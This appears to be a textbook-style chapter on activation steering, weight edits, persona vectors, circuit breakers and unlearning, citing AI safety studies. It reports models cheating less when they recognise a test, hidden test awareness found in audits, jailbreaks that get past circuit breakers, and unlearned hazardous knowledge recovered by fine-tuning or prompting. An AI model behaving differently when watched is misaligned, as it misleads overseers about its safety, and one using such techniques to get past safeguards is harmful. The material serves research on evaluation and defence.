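Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects in the same model. The researchers steered with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20.

Accuracy on MMLU was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply at the extremes. The researchers were surprised that this range was the same for all 29 features. Results on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, were similar. If other features share this range, operators would not have to find each feature's limit separately. But 29 is a tiny sample of the millions of features in the dictionary, and the researchers had picked features with related subjects.

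They then measured bias and political answers within the safe range. The table shows the results as they raised a feature's strength from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Effect related to its label | Effect on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias rose by 10% | Age bias rose by 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |
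| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers fell by 47% | Anti-immigration answers fell from 25% to nearly 0% |
| Political neutrality and independence | Anti-abortion answers rose from 32% to 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 24% |

Steering within this range therefore did not harm the model's knowledge, but it could still change its opinions in unwanted ways. A feature specifically about immigration changed the immigration answers by only 3.9%, much less than the abortion feature did. The feature for gender bias awareness made the model more biased, perhaps because it drew attention to gender where it was irrelevant.

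Two features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance", did better. Strengthening either one tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions. At strength 5, "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing the model's accuracy on the test. "Neutrality and Impartiality" may have lowered accuracy slightly.

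The measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from only 10 sampled answers. They also used only multiple-choice questions, which poorly predict a model's output in conversation. They applied steering to the user's question as well as the answer, so a feature could change how the model interpreted the question.

In a preliminary comparison from the same study, prompts designed to shift the model's answers on abortion and immigration had side effects comparable to those of steering. If that holds more widely, side effects are not a reason to prefer prompting over steering, but steering would also not be the more precise tool. Anthropic concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that steered models need careful evaluation before deployment.

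### Steering in safety audits

A company can also steer a model during safety tests before release, to see how it would behave in different circumstances. No customer uses the steered model, so side effects can distort the test results but can't harm users.

The main target has been evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it recognizes a test, the results will overstate how safe it is in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this with an environment that gave Anthropic's models an opportunity to cheat. When one added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single environment and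 an unusually blatant hint, but it shows how large the problem could be.

Auditors can try to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, since they can't remove every hint from a test. Anthropic did this in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful system prompts and with misuse, while other results changed little. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in ordinary tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker.

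A third possibility is that some of the increase may come from the disturbance that even a random vector causes, and not from the loss of evaluation awareness. A comparison with random vectors of the same size would help separate the two effects. Steering also reduced how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but seemed to have much less effect on its unstated awareness. Fully removing that awareness might have changed the model's behavior more.

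Auditors need to read a model's activations to find awareness that the model doesn't express. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They gave the first copy a higher reward when the reconstruction was better. The trained pairs captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, although the descriptions sometimes contained invented details.

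During the Opus 4.6 audit, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its text did not say so. Nobody can check such a reading directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that signs of test awareness were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and that they became rarer when the team rewrote tests to be more realistic.

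The same tool can turn an edited description into a steering vector. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a character who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of the first line, the description suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed activations from both versions. They steered with the difference Δ at that one token:

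h′ = h + α|h| × Δ/|Δ|

With α = 0.5, for example, the push is half as long as the activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, so it is too unreliable for controlling a product. It is more useful for checking a description, because it shows that the model actually used the planned rhyme.

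Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers experiments on inhibiting evaluation awareness and on steering against grader awareness, the model's recognition that its work will be scored. Steering against grader awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. Anthropic also reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, also released in June 2026, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behavior so far.

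Signs of test awareness had become more common by November. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, auditors found internal signs that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the tests is one way to get such an estimate, if the steering changes little else.

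### Steering in deployed products

The closest public evidence of steering in a current commercial product comes from a safeguard that Anthropic soon withdrew. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), said the company would limit the model's usefulness for developing competing frontier language models through "methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Users would still get an answer from Fable 5, but with no notice that its quality had been limited. For requests about cybersecurity and biology, the product openly switched to a less capable model.

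Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Within days the company apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". Willison recorded that it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8. The revised system card describes classifiers that detect restricted requests and trigger the switch. The switch sends the request to another model and doesn't require steering. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also describes that model's cybersecurity safeguards as classifiers.

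Anthropic publicly named steering vectors as an option for a product used by the general public. It is unclear whether the company ever steered a customer's request this way, because the phrase "methods such as" doesn't establish which of the three methods it used. It is also unclear how much worse the affected answers were, or whether any of the company's current products use steering. These cases all concern Anthropic, so they are not evidence about other companies. Lu and colleagues describe putting activation capping into production as an open challenge.

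Customers would have trouble detecting steering themselves, because they see only the text, and moderate steering can leave it fluent. A deliberately weakened answer could look like an ordinary mistake. Even a customer who noticed the drop in quality couldn't tell whether it came from a steering vector, a changed prompt or different weights.

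## Building the change into the weights

Steering normally needs software that edits activations every time the model runs. A developer can instead change the weights so that the model computes the edited activations itself. Anyone can then run the model with ordinary software, and every copy includes the change. This matters most to companies that publish their weights, because they can't make users add a steering vector. It also makes generation slightly faster, but adding a vector takes little time anyway.

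Once the change is in the weights, however, an operator can no longer adjust it for each request. Later training can also undo it, as harmless fine-tuning undid much of DPO's protection.

### Steering as a weight edit

The last step of each MLP multiplies a list of neuron activities x by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose a developer chooses a steering vector v and a second vector u, and replaces W with W + vuᵀ. The new output is

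(W + vuᵀ)x = Wx + (u·x)v

so the layer now also adds v, with a strength of u·x. For example, let v be (−1, 0) and u be (0, 0.5, 0). The input (1, 4, 2) gives a strength of 2, so the layer adds (−2, 0). The input (1, 0, 2) gives a strength of 0, and the layer adds nothing extra.

Some familiar edits are special cases of this formula. If one entry of x hardly changes from token to token, a u that is nonzero only at that entry gives ordinary vector addition. If v has length 1 and uᵀ is −vᵀW, the edit removes the component along v from the layer's output, which is orthogonal projection. Removing v from the whole residual stream requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream. Capping and hard gates don't fit the formula because they need a threshold, and u·x has none.

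### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model

A much-discussed experiment from November 2026 turned out to be steering of this kind. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at math without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 (a set of 500 math problems) rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues took this as evidence that language models can read and write other networks' weights natively.

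Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works through what Astra did. The small model tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of space, and 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and took the difference in means. This gave it a loop direction v. It then edited columns of W in two layers. Each column w is the vector that one neuron adds, and the edit was

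w′ = w − α(v·w)v

At α = 1, the neuron no longer pushes toward looping. At α = 6, it pushes away from looping, so a neuron that added 0.1 along v now adds −0.5. Every edited column changes by a multiple of v, so the edited matrix has the form W + vuᵀ.

Astra found the settings by trial and error on training problems. Editing every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33% at α = 1 and 48% at α = 3, while a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version edited only 64 columns per layer, with α = 6, and reached 55%.

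Wang and colleagues conclude that this edit is context-dependent activation steering, with a fixed direction, v, and a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They improved the edit by training the vector that sets the strength, u. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for u with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values within set limits. The program solves for a u that pushes looping tokens away from v by at least a set amount and barely moves productive ones. The resulting edit changed about an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. Barry also concludes that a plain steering vector does the same job.

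Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, reached a similar result by fine-tuning up to 139,750 weights on the model's own correct answers. Training concentrated the change on the most nearly constant entry in each of the first three layers, so the edit acted as a constant vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the edited model's accuracy. With a 4,096-token limit, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%, but at 32,768 tokens Astra's led by about six points. Combining Astra's edit with Syed's at half strength gave 62.2%, so the two seem to fix partly different problems.

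None of these edits taught the model any mathematics. Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, but made no meaningful difference. Pushing along a direction can remove a problem that hides an existing ability, but it couldn't add a new one.

### Where steering and fine-tuning part ways

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask how much of ordinary fine-tuning an activation edit can reproduce. For small weight changes, editing an MLP's input can reproduce nearly every effect of fine-tuning that MLP. The exception is a change to the MLP's last matrix, which only an edit after the MLP can reproduce. They recommend editing the residual stream after the MLP's output joins it, because that output made up only 40% to 70% of the activation's size in the model they measured.

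Trained edits at that point brought average accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while adjusting only 0.04% as many parameters. These edits depend on the activation, so the result doesn't show that a single fixed difference in means can replace fine-tuning.

A small example shows why the two still differ. Suppose a layer turns x into x + max(0, x), and we want it to produce 2x. For inputs of 2 and −2, it gives 4 and −2 instead of 4 and −4. Rescaling what the layer adds can't correct the second output, because the layer adds nothing to −2. Rescaling the finished activation to correct the second output would also double the first, which is already right. We can get 2x by combining the two changes, first removing the layer's contribution, which leaves x, and then doubling the result. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of change together beat either one alone by up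 to 3.8%, provided they forced the two to learn different directions.

Other methods go straight from a concept to a weight edit. *Steer2Edit* converts a steering vector into separate edits of the form above for individual attention heads and neurons, without training. The aim is to change only the parts that govern a behavior instead of pushing every activation equally. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model on examples of a behavior and another on examples of its opposite, then computes

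new weights = original weights + k × (weights with the behavior − weights with its opposite)

This method resembles a difference in means, but it takes the difference between weights rather than activations. It often generalized further beyond its narrow training examples than activation steering did. Unlike the edit to Qwen, it can change every matrix in the model, so there is no reason to expect a single steering vector to reproduce its effect.

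### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character unintentionally. For example, training on wrong answers to grade-school math problems made models more malicious, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find such changes with concept directions and how to prevent them. Its experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

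The method is automatic once a developer names a trait and describes it in ordinary language. The pipeline writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, runs the model on both sets, and takes the difference in mean activations. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the final vector comes from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. This persona vector isolates a single trait, whereas the Assistant Axis separates one character from many others. The researchers mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but also tried politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

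A persona vector can show a change in a model's character before the model writes anything. When system prompts encouraged a trait to different degrees, the position of the model's activations along that trait's vector predicted how strongly its answer would express the trait. When fine-tuning made the model express more of a trait, it also tended to move activations along that trait's vector.

That makes it possible to check training data in advance. The measure is

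projection difference = average reading of the training answers − average reading of the model's own answers

If the training answers have a sycophancy reading of 5 and the model's own answers have a reading of 2, the difference is 3, and training will probably make the model more sycophantic. Subtracting the model's own reading matters because some questions may raise both readings whatever the answer.

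Anthropic tested the idea on a large collection of real conversations. Models trained on the samples with the highest projection difference expressed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the lowest usually expressed less. The pattern held even after a language model filtered out samples that openly showed the trait. Some flagged samples looked innocent. Requests for romantic role-play, for example, scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination, perhaps because the model had to guess what the user meant.

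### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Subtracting the persona vector whenever the fine-tuned model ran reversed the changes in character, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

Suppose a model needs a flattery reading 3 units higher than usual to fit a set of flattering training answers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to produce that increase. If the developer adds the 3 units with a steering vector during training, the weights don't have to change to produce them, and the reading returns to normal when the vector is removed. Anthropic compares this method to a vaccine. Steering during training kept traits from developing on data that would otherwise have caused them, with little or no loss on MMLU.

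*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* measures the difference between the two methods. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, using 20 differently worded questions and answers for each. The facts were true, but the model can't easily tell new facts from invented ones, so training on them may teach it to make things up. A judge model rated hallucination from 0 to 100. The table compares the two methods at strengths that brought this score back to its baseline.

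| Training | Hallucination score | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 20 | about 6% | baseline |
| Fine-tuning alone | above baseline | 93% | not reported here |
| Fine-tuning, then steering away from hallucination | about 20 | 37% | much lower |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | about 20 | 79% | nearly unchanged |

Preventative steering is clearly better here, but its side effect on new facts is larger than the researchers' word "minor" suggests. The model lost 14 points, or about 140 of the 1,000 facts. This may be because the vector had made the model more likely to state new facts, and that effect ended when the vector was removed.

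The researchers also tried preventative steering on harmless data, such as correct medical answers and answers the model had written itself. MMLU accuracy barely changed. In one preliminary run with a strong evil vector, it went from 72.4% before training to 72.3% after, compared with 68.8% after the same training without steering. But sycophancy and hallucination scores fell below their starting points, to about zero.

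The flattery example suggests why. If fitting the data requires no extra flattery and the developer adds 2 units anyway, training will tend to push the weights' contribution to −2 to compensate. Once the steering is removed, the model is less flattering than the original. So preventative steering can train a model against a trait, and using too much of it may overshoot. Less sycophancy is probably welcome, but the same process with a politeness vector would make the model less polite.

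MMLU is also a weak check for other changes. SteeringSafety found that reasoning scores can stay steady while social behavior and moral judgment shift, and the follow-up tests don't rule that out here. Preventative steering protects only against traits for which the developer has built a vector, so it doesn't protect against changes nobody anticipated.

### Circuit breakers and representation bending

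Preventative steering leaves the training objective alone. Other methods write a target for the activations into the objective itself. The best known is circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. It fine-tunes a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. If h is the original activation and h′ the new one, training reduces

max(0, cosine of h and h′) on harmful text
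|h′ − h| on harmless text

Suppose a harmful text produces the activation (3, 4). Changing it to (−4, 3) lowers the first penalty from 1 to 0, because the two vectors are perpendicular, but many other activations would do equally well. The objective doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that jailbreaks can make such models produce random, repeated and nonsensical text, which stops the attacker but is a poor way to refuse.

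Representation bending, from 2025, trains a model to move its activations on harmful text away from their old values, rather than to make them perpendicular to those values. The loss also penalizes changes to activations on harmless text. Further terms draw the activations for different harmful texts together and keep the model's harmless answers close to the original ones. Its developers reported that it reduced attack success by 95% in the best case.

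Circuit breakers have worked well against many automated attacks but less well against human attackers. Human testers working with Scale AI often got harmful answers from protected models by spreading a request over several messages. The training objective covers only the texts in its data set, so an attacker can look for prompts that get the harmful answer while producing activations different from those the texts produce.

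### COCA: changing the data

Yang and colleagues argue that these methods struggle because no straight boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts inside the model. Their remedy, concept concentration (COCA), changes the training data to make the boundary simpler. GPT-4o rewrites each refusal in the data so that it begins with explicit reasoning. For a question about evading the police, the new answer discusses the request, lists its concepts ("evading law enforcement" and "illegal activities"), assesses whether they are unsafe, and states the decision to refuse before giving the refusal.

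Training uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss, but it can still learn a form of steering. LoFiT learns a steering vector for each selected attention head and adds it to the head's output. ReFT learns an edit to a small part of the activation. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 harmful and 60,000 helpful instructions. The last column averages five math and coding tests.

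| Training | Average attack success, six jailbreaks | Code attack alone | Math and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, ordinary refusals | 44.9% | 77.0% | 43.6% |
| LoFiT, COCA data | 10.4% | 36.0% | 44.3% |
| ReFT, ordinary refusals | 44.3% | 83.0% | 43.3% |
| ReFT, COCA data | 22.4% | 48.0% | 43.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.8% | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| Circuit breakers, COCA data | 7.0% | 34.5% | 45.0% |

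The new data made LoFiT and ReFT much safer without reducing ability. The specific reasoning seems to matter, because replacing parts of it with a fixed, generic phrase raised the success rate of every jailbreak by 3.5 to 36 points. Circuit breakers were safer still on average and gained little from the new data. All the methods remained vulnerable to an attack that disguises the request as a programming task.

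Some of COCA's gain only makes up for a weak starting point. Attacks on Meta's chat version of the same model, which used none of these methods, succeeded 17.7% of the time on average. Compared with that version, COCA mainly helped against the code attack, which succeeded on Meta's version 68.5% of the time. COCA did slightly worse against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request.

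COCA also reduced over-refusal in a Qwen model from 32.8% to 21.2% of safe questions. That is still far above the 2.8% that Sheng and colleagues measured for the standard chat version, though the two teams counted refusals differently. The attacks used to test COCA all predate it. An attacker who knew that the model lists concepts before it answers could try to make it list harmless ones.

The theory behind COCA is weaker than the results. Yang and colleagues state a theorem that no edit can perfectly erase a harmful concept and keep anything else, unless the relationship is linear. This can't be right as stated. Suppose an activation has two entries, each randomly 1 or −1, where the first records harm and the second records an unrelated topic. Setting the first entry to 0 erases harm completely and leaves the topic intact. It also changes the activations less than replacing them all with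 their average would, which the theorem rules out. Concepts that are entangled in a real model may still be very hard to separate, but that is a question for experiments.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

A model that refuses to explain a cyberattack still contains the information needed to explain it. Unlearning methods aim to remove that information by training the model to forget a collection of hazardous texts. If they succeeded, a jailbreak could not recover it.

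In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap examined public models that others had trained to forget material related to WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the results in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On the usual test, where the model picks a letter from A to D, some models' scores had fallen close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

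This result shows that a score near 25% is poor evidence of forgetting. It doesn't show that the models would be useful to an attacker, because ranking the right answer first among four is easier than producing it unprompted. The other nine models may have lost more of the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form this test can't detect.

Shone and Dunlap found that the methods whose effects generalize best seem to work like a backdoor. Text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger, and the model's own neurons then disrupt the computation. Other methods let the model compute an answer through most of its layers, then suppress it near the end. Both resemble steering built in by training, since the weights add something that disrupts the answer when the input is of a certain kind. These methods appear to add an obstacle that hides an ability, whereas Astra's edit removed such an obstacle.

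Work from 2024 had already raised this suspicion. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove. Accuracy on other facts, which nobody could infer from the first set, returned to 88% of its original level. Recovering facts this way requires access to the weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service.

Prompts alone can sometimes recover information a model was trained to forget. In a controlled Microsoft Research study, models passed standard tests of forgetting but revealed the information when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, 2026). The researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), though typical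 recovery was probably lower. A company that relies on unlearning to keep dangerous knowledge from its customers would need to test it against people trying to get the knowledge back, including people who can only prompt the model.
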